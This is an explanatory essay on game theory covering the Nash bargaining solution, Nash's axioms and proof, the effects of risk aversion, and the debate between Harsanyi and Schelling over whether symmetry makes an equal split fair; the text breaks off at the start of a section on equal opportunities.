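# The Nash bargaining solution and why the symmetric split is judged fair

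## What is a bargaining problem, and why does it have so many equilibria?

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for dividing the benefits of cooperation, which the American mathematician John Nash published in 1950. In the simplest case, two people, Ada and Ben, can share 100 dollars if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing if they do not. When the two are in identical positions, the rule gives each of them 50 dollars. Many people would also call that division fair, though economists, philosophers and psychologists have offered different reasons why. Any explanation must account for the fact that a division of 99 dollars to 1 can be just as stable as 50 to 50, in the sense that neither person could do better by changing only their own choice.

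A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs that the parties can reach by agreement and the payoff each gets if they fail to agree. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered parties who can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way", such as two trading nations or an employer and a union. If only one deal benefited both, they would have nothing to bargain over. He assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, know each other's tastes and are equally skilled at bargaining. Real negotiators rarely fit that description, but these assumptions rule out bluffing and misunderstanding, so any remaining difficulty must lie in the problem itself.

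### Payoffs, gains and efficiency

Economists usually state the payoffs in utility, a number expressing how strongly a person prefers an outcome, measured by the gambles the person would accept. Suppose Ada's utility is 0 for no money and 1 for 100 dollars. If she finds 40 dollars for certain exactly as good as a fair coin toss between 100 dollars and nothing, then 40 dollars has a utility of one half for her. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, because multiplying all her numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, describes the same preferences. So if Ada and Ben each have a utility of one half, they are not necessarily equally pleased. Over small sums, a person's utility often rises roughly in proportion to money, so the rest of this example uses dollars in place of utility.

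The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the parties could reach by agreement. For Ada and Ben it is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), where neither gets anything, and at (100, 0) and (0, 100), where one of them gets all the money. Points inside the triangle are agreements that leave some of the money undivided. Nash also let the parties agree to a lottery between outcomes, so if two payoff pairs are feasible, every point on the straight line between them is too.

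The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that the parties receive if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). A party's gain is its payoff from an agreement minus its disagreement payoff, and the surplus is the total available by agreement minus the sum of the disagreement payoffs. In the basic example the surplus is 100 dollars. If Ada could collect 20 dollars elsewhere when the talks failed, the disagreement point would become (20, 0) and the surplus would shrink to 80 dollars. A division of 60 to Ada and 40 to Ben would then give each of them a gain of 40. The parties may also be able to influence the disagreement point, and Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to cases where each side can make threats.

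An agreement is efficient when no other agreement makes one party better off without making another worse off. The efficient divisions of the 100 dollars are those that leave none of it unclaimed.

None of this requires money. In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, can only barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, while Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, and Nash assigned each object a utility for each man. Bill values his own goods at 12 in total, and Jack values his at 6, so the disagreement point is (12, 6). Bill could trade everything except the box for the pen, the toy and the knife. By Nash's figures, Bill would then gain 12 and Jack 5. If Jack kept the knife but the bargain was otherwise the same, Bill would gain 6 and Jack 7. Both bargains are efficient and leave both men better off, but Bill prefers the first and Jack the second. It is not even clear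 what splitting the gains in half would mean here, since there is no fixed rate of exchange between the two men's units of utility.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone, and a single game may have many of them. The Nash bargaining solution, by contrast, is the one agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains. For Ada and Ben that product is 2,500 at 50–50 and only 99 at 99–1, so the bargaining solution is 50–50, although both divisions can be Nash equilibria.

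### The Nash demand game

To identify equilibria, we have to specify what the parties can do, and the Nash demand game does this with very simple rules. As Duman and Trockel (2020) describe it in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, the players name their demands simultaneously and independently. If the demands are jointly feasible, each player receives what he or she asked for. Otherwise, each receives the disagreement payoff. Ada and Ben get what they demand if their demands total 100 dollars or less, and both get nothing if the total is higher.

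Suppose Ada demands *x* dollars and Ben demands the remaining 100 − *x*, where *x* is any number from 0 to 100. Ada could instead demand a different amount while Ben's demand stays the same.

- If she asks for more than *x*, the demands add up to more than 100 and she receives nothing.
- If she asks for less than *x*, the demands still fit, but she receives only the smaller amount, and nobody collects the difference.

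Neither change makes her better off. The same reasoning applies to Ben, with 100 − *x* in place of *x*, so the pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium. Since the argument doesn't depend on the value of *x*, every pair of demands that adds up to 100 is a Nash equilibrium.

Even a split of 99 for Ada and 1 for Ben is an equilibrium. If Ada demands 99, Ben can ask for 1 dollar and get it. If he asks for 2, the total is 101 and he gets nothing, and if he asks for 50 cents he gets 50 cents. He may think Ada's demand outrageous, but he can't do better than a dollar. This assumes that Ben simply prefers more money to less. If he would rather get nothing than accept such a split, dollars misdescribe his payoffs, because his utility from the split is lower than his disagreement utility. For a Ben who cares only about money, even 100 and 0 is an equilibrium, since he gets nothing whatever he asks for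 and the definition requires only that he cannot do better.

If the players may name only whole dollars, the game has 101 equilibria of this kind. If they may name cents, it has 10,001, and if the money is perfectly divisible, the equilibria form a continuum from (100, 0) to (0, 100). The players' attitudes to risk don't rule out any of these equilibria, because the proof assumes only that each player prefers more money to less.

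Demands that do not add up to 100 are not in equilibrium, with one exception. If Ada asks for 40 and Ben for 50, either could gain by claiming the remaining 10 dollars. If Ada asks for 60 and Ben for 70, both get nothing, but Ada could get 30 by lowering her demand to that amount. The exception is when both demand the full 100. Neither can then gain by changing their own demand, because the only demand compatible with the other's 100 is zero, so this is an equilibrium even though the entire surplus is lost. There are also equilibria in which the players choose their demands at random and sometimes fail to agree.

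The game has many equilibria even if unclaimed money is not lost. In *Splitting a Pie*, Connell and Rasmusen prefer a version in which players whose demands add up to less than the pie divide all of it in proportion to what they asked for. Every pair of demands that exactly exhausts the pie is still an equilibrium, because asking for more causes a breakdown and asking for less reduces a player's share.

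Letting people announce firm positions does not reduce the number of equilibria either. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, consider a player who can commit to holding out for some share of a dollar. The other player can then do no better than commit to holding out for the remainder, so any division can be an equilibrium. They doubt that people can often make such commitments credible. This matters because a procedure in which nobody can bind themselves may narrow the possible divisions considerably.

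### Larger groups

A coalition is a group of parties who can secure a joint payoff by acting together. Suppose a coalition of *n* members can obtain 100 dollars if they all agree on how to divide it, and no smaller group can obtain anything. (If smaller groups can earn something on their own, their members may threaten to leave, and the divisions that survive every such threat are called the core.) Each member names a demand. If the demands add up to 100 dollars or less, each member receives what they demanded. Otherwise, they all receive nothing.

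Nearly the same argument works for larger groups. Suppose each member demands their share under some division of the 100 dollars with no negative shares. The others together have then claimed everything except that member's share, just as Ben claimed everything except Ada's. Asking for more destroys the agreement and asking for less forfeits money, so every such division is an equilibrium. For five people, the equilibria include 20 dollars each, and also 96 dollars for one member and 1 dollar for each of the others.

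Larger groups can fall into a wasteful equilibrium more easily because it takes less extreme demands. Two people are stuck only if each demands the full 100 dollars. Three people are stuck if each demands 50, because any two of them already claim the full 100, so the third would get nothing by backing down. With eleven people, demands of 10 dollars each are enough. Nobody is being greedy in any ordinary sense, and the demands total only 110 dollars, but no one would gain by asking for less.

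The demand game requires unanimity, but majority rule can also leave every outcome possible. In *Bargaining*, Osborne (2025) examines a group in which a randomly chosen member proposes an alternative and the members vote on it. If a majority votes in favour, the process ends; otherwise it starts again. Every alternative is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of equilibrium that rules out threats nobody would carry out.

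### What the equilibria leave open

In the two-person game, self-interest is enough to correct most kinds of waste. If money is left unclaimed, a player can gain by demanding more. If Ada and Ben together demand more than the total, but Ben's demand leaves some money over, Ada can gain by lowering her demand to that amount. Neither player can fix the outcome alone if both demand the whole sum. But self-interest doesn't determine who gets what, because among the efficient divisions each extra dollar for Ada is a dollar less for Ben.

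Which division two people reach depends on what each expects the other to demand. Suppose that Ada and Ben live in a town where the older party to any deal takes 70 per cent, and Ada is older. She does best to ask for 70 because she expects him to ask for 30, and he does best to ask for 30 because he expects her to ask for 70, so both expectations prove correct. In a town where equal shares are the custom, the same two people with the same preferences would each expect the other to ask for 50, and they would again be right. Being an equilibrium is therefore no evidence that a division is fair, and a person who thinks 99–1 is unfair cannot object that it is unstable. If 50–50 has a special standing, it must come from some further principle or from some fact about how people reason and what they are used to.

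### Indeterminacy before Nash

Economists knew about this gap long before they described it in terms of equilibrium. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth imagined Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, with both the wage and the amount of work open to negotiation. If the two picked a contract at random, they could very likely find another that suited both of them better. Eventually they would reach a contract that no change could improve for one without harming the other. Edgeworth called the set of such contracts the contract curve. The relevant part runs from the contract at which Friday is indifferent between accepting and having no contract to the one at which Crusoe is, and moving along it helps one man and hurts the other. Edgeworth called a contract indeterminate when there are indefinitely many of these final settlements, and he called the resulting evil "deadlock".

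Competition can narrow the range of possible settlements. If a second Crusoe and a second Friday join, identical to the originals, the most lopsided contracts break down, because someone on the favoured side can offer both people on the other side slightly better terms and leave a rival without a partner. The range keeps narrowing as the numbers on each side grow, until only one settlement remains in a perfect market. Two isolated people have no rivals, so competition can't narrow their range. Edgeworth thought that trade unions, cooperative associations and governments were often in much the same position, and he concluded that such parties needed "a principle of arbitration".

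Edgeworth rejected equal division as a way to choose among contracts. He considered it a metaphysical dogma that an entrepreneur and a worker should take equal shares of the product. The two make different kinds of sacrifice, and if equal shares lay off the contract curve, both would have reason to bargain back to the curve. He favored the contract that gives the parties the greatest total utility. He allowed that they might instead agree to "split the difference", and he regarded the attraction of a middle point as a rudimentary form of justice. This is an early hint that people may see the middle of a bargaining range as fair, although the middle need not be an equal division of anything.

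For decades afterwards, as Binmore and colleagues recount, economists tended to agree that the outcome must depend on something they vaguely called "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern game theory with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), left the division to psychological properties of the players that their theory did not describe. Nash complained in 1950 that their theory "makes no attempt to find a value" for games in general, meaning a figure for what the opportunity to play is worth to each player. They had found values only for two-person zero-sum games, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. Ada and Ben's game is not zero-sum, because both lose if they fail to agree. Nash held that it should have a value as well, and that rational bargainers should be able to work it out.

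In 1953, in a passage that Duman and Trockel reproduce, Nash wrote that the demand game "will generally have an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points", and he called the lack of a unique answer troublesome. He offered two remedies. In the first, he slightly smoothed the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands and looked at which equilibria remain as the smoothing shrinks to zero. In the second, he set aside demands and counter-demands, listed general properties that any reasonable agreement should have, and proved that only one agreement in each bargaining problem has them all.

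## How does Nash's solution choose one division?

Only one rule satisfies the properties that Nash listed as his second remedy. For any bargaining problem, it selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains.

A rule of this kind can describe what bargainers will agree on or prescribe what a good arbitrator would recommend, as Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Nash meant his rule to describe what highly rational people would do, although he also called the agreements it selects "fair bargains". Evidence that real negotiators behave differently would count against the rule as a description but would not by itself discredit it as a recommendation.

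### The four requirements

Let *S* be the set of utility pairs (*u*₁, *u*₂) the parties can reach, and let *c*(*S*) be the pair the rule selects. Nash set each party's disagreement utility to zero, so *u*₁ and *u*₂ are gains over disagreement. He considered only problems in which both parties could gain something.

The efficiency axiom excludes any agreement that both parties could improve on. If *S* contains the pairs *a* and *b*, and *b* gives both parties more than *a* does, then *c*(*S*) is not *a*. Nash reasoned that each person wants as much as possible from the final bargain, so the two would not agree on *a*.

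The symmetry axiom applies when swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, meaning that whenever *S* contains (*a*, *b*) it also contains (*b*, *a*). Then *c*(*S*) must lie on the line *u*₁ = *u*₂, so both parties get the same utility. Nash presented the axiom as expressing equal bargaining skill.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the chosen agreement stay the same when only other agreements become unavailable. Formally, if *T* contains *S*, and *c*(*T*) lies in *S*, then *c*(*S*) = *c*(*T*). Suppose Ada and Ben would divide their 100 dollars equally, and then learn that Ada may not receive more than 60. Since 50–50 is still possible, the axiom requires them to stay with it. Nash argued that two people who regard *c*(*T*) as the fair bargain should be willing to promise not to seek anything outside *S*, and that this promise turns the larger problem into the smaller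 one. Critics reply that the lost options may have affected the bargaining.

Scale invariance requires that changing the units of one party's utility not change the agreement. If we multiply all of Ada's utilities by a positive number *a* and all of Ben's by a positive number *b*, the selected pair must change from (*c*₁, *c*₂) to (*ac*₁, *bc*₂). The rule therefore cannot depend on how the size of Ada's utility compares with the size of Ben's. Nash built this condition into his utility functions, whose units are arbitrary, rather than listing it as an axiom. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, stated it as a separate condition, and later authors usually count four axioms.

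### The proof

The proof begins with an arbitrary bargaining problem *S* and shows that the four requirements leave only one possible answer.

1. Find the point in *S* where the product *u*₁*u*₂ is largest. Such a point exists because *S* is bounded and includes its own edges. There is only one, because if two different points tied, the point halfway between them would have a larger product, and the parties can reach that point by tossing a coin. For example, the gains (2, 8) and (8, 2) both have a product of 16, while the midpoint (5, 5) has a product of 25.
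2. Divide all of Ada's utilities by her gain at this point, and all of Ben's by his. The point moves to (1, 1). Every product in *S* shrinks by the same factor, so (1, 1) still has the largest product, which is now 1.
3. Show that no point in *S* has *u*₁ + *u*₂ greater than 2. Suppose *S* contained (3, 0). It would then contain the whole line from (1, 1) to (3, 0), including (1.2, 0.9), which is a tenth of the way along. But the product there is 1.08, and no product can exceed 1. The same thing happens with any point (*x*, *y*) whose coordinates add up to more than 2. Moving a small fraction *t* of the way towards it raises the product by about *t*(*x* + *y* − 2), which is positive.
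4. Draw a square *T* with one side on the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2, centred on the diagonal *u*₁ = *u*₂ and large enough to contain all of *S*. This square is symmetric, even if *S* is not.
5. Apply symmetry and efficiency to *T*. By symmetry, *c*(*T*) is on the diagonal. Every other point of *T* on the diagonal is worse for both parties than (1, 1), so efficiency leaves only (1, 1).
6. Apply independence of irrelevant alternatives. Since *T* contains *S* and the point (1, 1) lies in *S*, the solution of *S* must also be (1, 1).
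7. Return to the original units. By scale invariance, the solution of the original problem is the point found in step 1.

The product rule meets all four requirements. Changing the units of one party's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Swapping the parties doesn't change a product, so in a symmetric problem the one agreement with the largest product must lie on the diagonal. Removing other agreements doesn't change which one has the largest product. An agreement that gives both parties more also has a larger product.

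### What each axiom contributes

The proof applies symmetry only to the square *T*, which may not resemble the parties' actual situation. Scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives then extend the result to problems in which the parties' positions differ. Someone could therefore accept that interchangeable people should get equal payoffs but reject Nash's solution for people who are not interchangeable.

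Without symmetry, the other three axioms allow a family of rules. Kıbrıs describes them as weighted Nash rules, which raise each party's gain to an exponent representing that party's bargaining power, then multiply the results. With exponents of 0.7 for Ada and 0.3 for Ben, the product is largest when Ada gets 70 of the 100 dollars. A town where the older party always takes 70 per cent can therefore satisfy every requirement except symmetry.

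Efficiency is almost redundant. Roth showed that we can replace it with a requirement that theorists generally consider more elementary, that each party does better than under disagreement. Suppose a rule gave Ada and Ben 40 dollars each and wasted the other 20. If we shrink every payoff by a fifth, the two have at most 80 dollars to share. The smaller problem lies inside the original one and still contains (40, 40), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must choose (40, 40) again. But scale invariance requires the choice to shrink to (32, 32), so no rule can satisfy both requirements. Roth's general proof uses the same contradiction to rule out every wasteful agreement in which both parties gain.

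### The barter between Bill and Jack

Nash applied his rule to the two barterers, Bill and Jack, whose goods have these utilities:

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

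In the solution, Bill hands over the book, whip, ball and bat, which are worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack. Jack hands over the pen, toy and knife, which are worth 4 to him and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60.

Changing any one item in the trade lowers the product of the gains. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, for a product of 56. If Jack kept the knife, Bill would gain 6 and Jack 7, for a product of 42. Lotteries don't raise the product either. Tossing a coin to decide whether Bill keeps the ball gives average gains of 13 and 4.5, and a product of 58.5.

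The two columns use unrelated units, so we can't conclude that Bill does more than twice as well as Jack. If we doubled every number in Jack's column, the three products would become 120, 112 and 84, and the men would still make the same trade.

The answer changes if the numbers are dollar values and the men can pay each other. Their gains can then be added, and the men make the total as large as possible by giving each good to whoever values it more. The ball is worth 2 dollars to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so Bill keeps it. The trade in goods then gains Bill 14 dollars and Jack 4, for a total of 18. Bill pays Jack 5 dollars, so each gains 9. The product of their gains is 81, which is more than any barter could reach. More generally, Nash concluded that bargainers will make the same money profit if they can pay each other and their utility is roughly proportional to money over the relevant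 range.

### Splitting the difference

This gives a simple formula for dividing money. Let *M* be the total that the parties can obtain together, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what each would receive without an agreement. The surplus is *s* = *M* − *d*₁ − *d*₂. If one party gains *g*, the other gains *s* − *g*, and the product of the gains is

*g*(*s* − *g*) = *s*²/4 − (*g* − *s*/2)².

The squared term on the right can only reduce the product, so the product is largest when *g* = *s*/2. Each party therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

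*x*₁ = *d*₁ + (*M* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, and *x*₂ = *d*₂ + (*M* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

Teaching slides from AGSM, an Australian business school, apply Nash's solution to two people, Ned and Homer, who can create 150 dollars of value together. Ned would have 50 dollars without Homer, and Homer would have nothing without Ned. The surplus is therefore 100 dollars, and each gains half of it, so Ned gets 100 and Homer gets 50. If they instead split the money equally, at 75 each, Ned would gain only 25 and Homer 75, and the product of their gains would fall from 2,500 to 1,875.

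The first share also equals (*M* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2. So each extra dollar Ned could get on his own raises his share by 50 cents and lowers Homer's by 50 cents. If both men's alternatives improve by the same amount, the division does not change.

The formula assumes that money can move between the parties. Course slides from the University of Michigan describe a partnership that pays its members 4 and 6, while each would have 2 alone. The surplus is 6, so each should end up with 5, and the second partner has to pay 1 to the first. If no payment were possible, Nash's solution would leave them with 4 and 6, because the partnership is better for both than staying apart.

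### When equal positions in money are not equal in utility

Ned and Homer get different sums because their alternatives to an agreement differ. Even when both parties would get nothing without an agreement, Nash's solution can divide money unequally, because the symmetry axiom applies to utilities rather than to money.

Suppose Ada's utility is the number of dollars she receives, and Ben's is the square root of the number he receives. Ben is risk-averse. He would accept 25 dollars for certain in place of a fair coin toss between 100 dollars and nothing, since the square root of 25 is half the square root of 100. Ada would want 50 dollars. If Ada gets *x* of the 100 dollars, the product of their gains is *x*√(100 − *x*). This is largest when its square, *x*²(100 − *x*), is largest, which calculus shows is at *x* = 200/3. Ada gets about 67 dollars and Ben about 33, and the product is about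 385, compared with about 354 at an equal division.

This doesn't violate the symmetry axiom, because the problem is not symmetric. An equal division of the money gives Ada half of her highest possible utility and gives Ben about 71 per cent of his. Kıbrıs does the same calculation for a country negotiating to join the European Union, where the two sides must agree on the country's tariff on EU goods. When each side's utility is proportional to the tariff it wins or avoids, the solution is the midpoint of the range of possible tariffs. When only the candidate country has square-root utility, it gets a third of the range. When both sides have square-root utility, the solution is again the midpoint.

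We can see why by comparing the risks each person would take for one more dollar. At 50–50, Ada would accept a chance of almost 2 per cent that the talks collapse in order to raise her share to 51, while Ben would accept only about 1 per cent for the same gain. At 67–33, both would accept about 1.5 per cent. Rausser and Simon (2016) state the general condition in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. At the solution, the extra utility a party would get from a slightly larger share, divided by the utility it already has, must be equal for both parties.

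Kıbrıs reports that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, for agreements without risk, a party's payoff under Nash's solution rises as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* extends the analysis to negotiations that divide the money over several rounds, where each round's disagreement point depends on what the parties have already agreed. The more risk-averse party still gets no more than half.

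### How far does the penalty for risk aversion extend?

The 67–33 division involves no gamble, so it is odd that Ben's dislike of gambles costs him money. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) discusses an explanation Roth gave in 1985. A bargainer does not know what the other will do and so faces some chance that the talks will fail, which Roth called strategic risk. Volij and Winter object that Nash's model does not include this chance. They also point to a contrasting case, in which two people who enjoy risk bargain over a dollar. Nash's solution then has them toss a coin for the whole dollar, however much either of them enjoys risk.

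Part of the difficulty is that the standard theory of utility uses a single curve to represent both how a person feels about risk and how much an additional dollar matters to someone who already has some. Volij and Winter repeated the analysis with a theory by the economist Menahem Yaari that separates the two. Under that theory, if both parties are risk-averse, the degree of their aversion has no effect on the division. The penalty on Ben therefore depends on the standard account of choice under risk as well as on Nash's axioms.

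Rausser and Simon found that, even within the standard account, greater risk aversion does not always weaken a bargainer. A person can be more risk-averse than another about nearly every gamble, except those with some chance of a breakdown or a very poor deal, and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent. Under Nash's solution, aversion to gambles that might end badly weakens a bargainer, while aversion to gambles among good outcomes has no consistent effect.

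Risk aversion can be an advantage when the agreement is a gamble. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement would. A more risk-averse person needs better terms to accept such a gamble, and Nash's solution provides them.

Suppose Ada and Ben can win a 100-dollar prize that they cannot divide, so they can negotiate only over each person's chance of getting it. If they fail to agree, each receives 25 dollars for certain. To Ada, 25 dollars is worth as much as a 25 per cent chance of the prize. To Ben, with his square-root utility, it is worth as much as a 50 per cent chance. These chances add up to 75 per cent, and Nash's solution splits the remaining 25 percentage points equally, so Ada gets a 37.5 per cent chance of the prize and Ben gets 62.5 per cent. If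 disagreement left them both with nothing, each would get a 50 per cent chance, and Ben's risk aversion would not affect the result.

In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) tested both predictions in three experiments. The results supported the models, including the exception for agreements that could turn out worse than disagreement. However, the effects of risk aversion may be small at the stakes they used.

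Nash's solution also leaves out how people reach an agreement, and a model of that process can give a different answer. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, analysed two people who each demand the same share, more than half, and produce nothing until one gives in. More risk-averse people give in sooner. If everyone bargains within a single population, having more risk-averse opponents makes a person better off, as in Nash's theory, but it makes them worse off if the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers.

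## What does the symmetry axiom assume, and can it be justified?

When two people are in identical positions, symmetry and efficiency together imply an equal split. So anyone who agrees that Ada and Ben should not waste money but sees nothing wrong with a 70–30 split must reject symmetry.

### What the axiom covers

The symmetry axiom also covers problems that become symmetric only once we choose suitable units for the two parties' utilities. Suppose Ada and Ben have to divide 100 vouchers, each worth 1 dollar to her and 3 dollars to him. They cannot pay each other, and each one's utility is proportional to money. Measured in dollars, the problem is not symmetric, because Ben can get up to 300 and Ada only up to 100. But if we count his utility in units of 3 dollars, the problem is symmetric, so each must receive 50 vouchers, which are worth 50 dollars to Ada and 150 dollars to Ben.

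The symmetry axiom assumes that nothing about the parties matters except the payoffs they can reach. If Ada's and Ben's possible payoffs mirror each other, the problem is symmetric and the axiom requires equal payoffs, even if Ada did nine-tenths of the work that earned the 100 dollars or Ben needs the money more.

### Skill, impartiality or rationality

If the axiom represents equal bargaining skill, as Nash proposed in 1950, it is an assumption about the bargainers that is true of some pairs and false of others. It is false, for example, if Ada negotiates for a living and Ben has never haggled. On this reading the axiom also has no moral content, because equal shares result from equal skill, as a draw in a tug-of-war results from equal strength.

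Nash withdrew this interpretation in his 1953 paper. He now thought that bargaining ability had no place in a theory of sufficiently intelligent and rational people, because the term suggests skill in duping the other person, and nobody can be duped when both sides know everything relevant. He took the axiom to mean that only differences in the mathematical description of the game matter. This stronger claim implies that two fully rational people with mirror-image payoffs will get equal payoffs, whoever they are.

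The axiom can also be a demand that an arbitrator not favour either party without a reason. The economist Thomas Schelling noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had recast Nash's theory in terms of arbitration rather than strategy. An arbitrator has to justify a single outcome, and symmetry can provide a justification even if the parties would never have reached that outcome by themselves.

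### The argument from limited information

Arbitrators can defend symmetry on the grounds that they have no reason to give one party more when they know only the possible payoffs and these are the same for both. We can turn this argument into a short proof.

1. Suppose that an arbitrator follows a rule that gives Ada *a* and Ben *b* in a symmetric problem.
2. Now swap the names, so that Ada has Ben's position and Ben has hers. If the rule pays no attention to names, the payoffs must change places too, and Ada now gets *b* while Ben gets *a*.
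3. Because the problem is symmetric, swapping the names leaves the set of possible payoffs exactly as it was. The arbitrator is looking at the same problem twice.
4. If the rule gives only one answer to each problem, the two answers must be the same, so *a* equals *b*.

The proof needs the rule to ignore names and to give a single answer. Without the second condition, an arbitrator could say that 80–20 and 20–80 are both acceptable, which treats Ada and Ben alike. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) uses an axiom of this weaker kind, called anonymity. It requires only that if a rule accepts an agreement in a symmetric problem, it also accepts the agreement with the parties' payoffs swapped.

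An arbitrator who accepts both 80–20 and 20–80 could toss a coin to choose between them. Nash's theory allows this, and he noted that a "fair bargain" might consist of using a probability method to decide who gains. If utility is proportional to money, even a toss for the whole 100 dollars gives each person an expected utility of 50, the same as an equal division. The toss and the equal division are the same point on Nash's graph, so his axioms give no basis for preferring one to the other, and anyone who thinks the equal division is fairer needs a reason other than symmetry.

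When both people are risk-averse, efficiency rather than symmetry separates the coin toss from the equal split. Suppose both have Ben's square-root utility. The toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5, and an equal split gives each about 7.1. Symmetry permits either option because each gives the two people equal utility, but efficiency excludes the toss because the equal split is better for both.

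The larger weakness is that the proof restricts only a rule, but Ada and Ben know more than their payoffs. They also know which of them is older, who spoke first and what their neighbours usually do, and the proof gives them no reason to ignore these facts. If both expect the older party to take 70 dollars, it does not help Ben to learn that a rule based only on payoffs would have given him 50.

Real arbitrators also know more than the payoffs. If Ada did most of the work, an arbitrator applying the axiom has to set that fact aside and needs a separate reason to do so. The argument from ignorance can't provide one, because the arbitrator knows what Ada did.

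### Harsanyi's postulate

The economist John Harsanyi argued that symmetry follows from how rational people expect one another to behave. In 1956 he wrote that two parties in completely symmetric positions would tend to share the net gain equally, since neither would offer better terms than the other would offer in return. If two firms shared a market and had the same costs, size, resources and even personalities, he thought everyone would expect them to agree on equal profits.

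Harsanyi stated the idea more generally in 1957, in *Bargaining in Ignorance of the Opponents’ Utility Function*, as the requirement that the same formula determine what each party gets, with the two parties' variables exchanged. He called this the fundamental postulate of the theory of bargaining he was building on Nash's work and on an earlier account of concessions by the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen. The intuition was that rational bargainers do not expect a rational opponent to concede more than they would concede themselves under similar conditions.

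If Ada expects to receive 80 dollars from Ben, who is in exactly the same position, she must explain why he would accept 20. If she would never accept 20 herself, she seems to have no grounds for expecting him to. The difficulty is what counts as "similar conditions". In the town where the older party takes 70 per cent, both people may follow the same principle of asking for 70 if they are older and 30 if they are younger. Ada, who is older, would accept 30 if Ben were the older one. She expects no concession that she wouldn't make in his place, but the outcome is still 70–30.

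### Schelling's objection

Schelling replied in a 1959 paper, reprinted in his book the following year, that called on game theorists to abandon symmetry. He separated two claims in Harsanyi's postulate. The first is that every bargaining problem has a particular outcome that rational players recognise, and know that other rational players recognise, as the solution. The second is that mathematical symmetry determines that outcome. Schelling was willing to grant the first for the sake of argument, but denied that the second follows from it.

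His test was to look for a mistake in an unequal agreement. Two players can divide 100 dollars, their utility is proportional to money, and both know this. They quickly agree that A will get 80 and B will get 20. B explains that he expected A to demand 80, knew that A expected to get it, and knew that A knew B would accept. A gives a matching account. Their expectations were all correct and consistent, so it is hard to say what either player got wrong. If B had insisted on 50 while A still expected 80, each would have been mistaken about the other, and an observer couldn't tell which had been irrational.

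The players can expect 80–20 for any reason, as long as each expects the other to rely on it. They may have seen the figures on a blackboard, or read that two other people divided their money that way. We could call the agreement irrational by making symmetry part of the definition of rationality, but Schelling objected that symmetry would then be a separate axiom again, and the theory would have no bearing on what people do.

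He then objected to his own argument, suggesting that the 80–20 agreement might never happen. There are 9,999 ways to divide 100 dollars in whole cents that give each player something, and two people choosing at random would almost certainly not pick the same one. They need some feature that makes one division stand out. If they have only the numbers to go on, 50–50 is the only division that treats both sides alike, which makes it an excellent one to coordinate on.

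Schelling accepted this as a reason for symmetry, but he thought it changed the axiom's status. Symmetry is useful because it helps bargainers coordinate, and any other clue that both can notice is useful for the same reason, such as a custom, a precedent or a mark on the page. An outcome that stands out in this way is now called a focal point. How often people choose the symmetric outcome over other focal points depends on how they think, and can't be worked out mathematically. He concluded that even a theory of how rational people should play has an inherently empirical part.

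Schelling thought the same reasoning could explain the appeal of Nash's solution. He considered two players facing a curve of all the efficient agreements, who both already find Nash's point on it a natural bargain. He asked what they would do if they had to choose their payoffs without talking. Next, he supposed that they would get nothing unless their choices landed exactly on the curve. Finally, he removed the conflict, so that they would win identical prizes wherever on the curve they managed to meet. He conjectured that they would choose Nash's point every time, because they needed a single point and could both find this one. Perhaps, then, game theorists find the point compelling in bargaining because it is useful for coordination. His conjecture rested on introspection, and he said that experiments could test it.

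The meaning of symmetry is also less clear when the two sides' payoffs are not mirror images. In 1955, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed another mathematical solution that conflicted with Nash's. Schelling took this as a sign that mathematicians may not share enough taste to coordinate on one definition of symmetry.

Reasoning from symmetry can even harm both players. Luce and Raiffa discussed a game with two good outcomes, one better for each player, in which both lose if they fail to choose matching strategies. They argued that whatever case one player makes for their preferred outcome, the other can make a matching case for theirs, so it "seems inevitable that we both lose". Schelling replied that sensible players would look for some accidental difference between them and use it, even though one of them would then get the smaller prize. Only a clue that favours one side can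 help them here, so rational players have a reason to accept it.

Innocenti argues in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* (2005) that Harsanyi and Schelling had offered different ways to connect bargaining with strategy by the early 1960s, and that economists later fully developed only Harsanyi's.

### Equal opportunities and unequal results

Schelling also attacked the assumption that the two parties have the same moves available. Harsanyi had required bargainers to follow identical rules of behaviour, and Schelling asked what would happen if they strictly did so.

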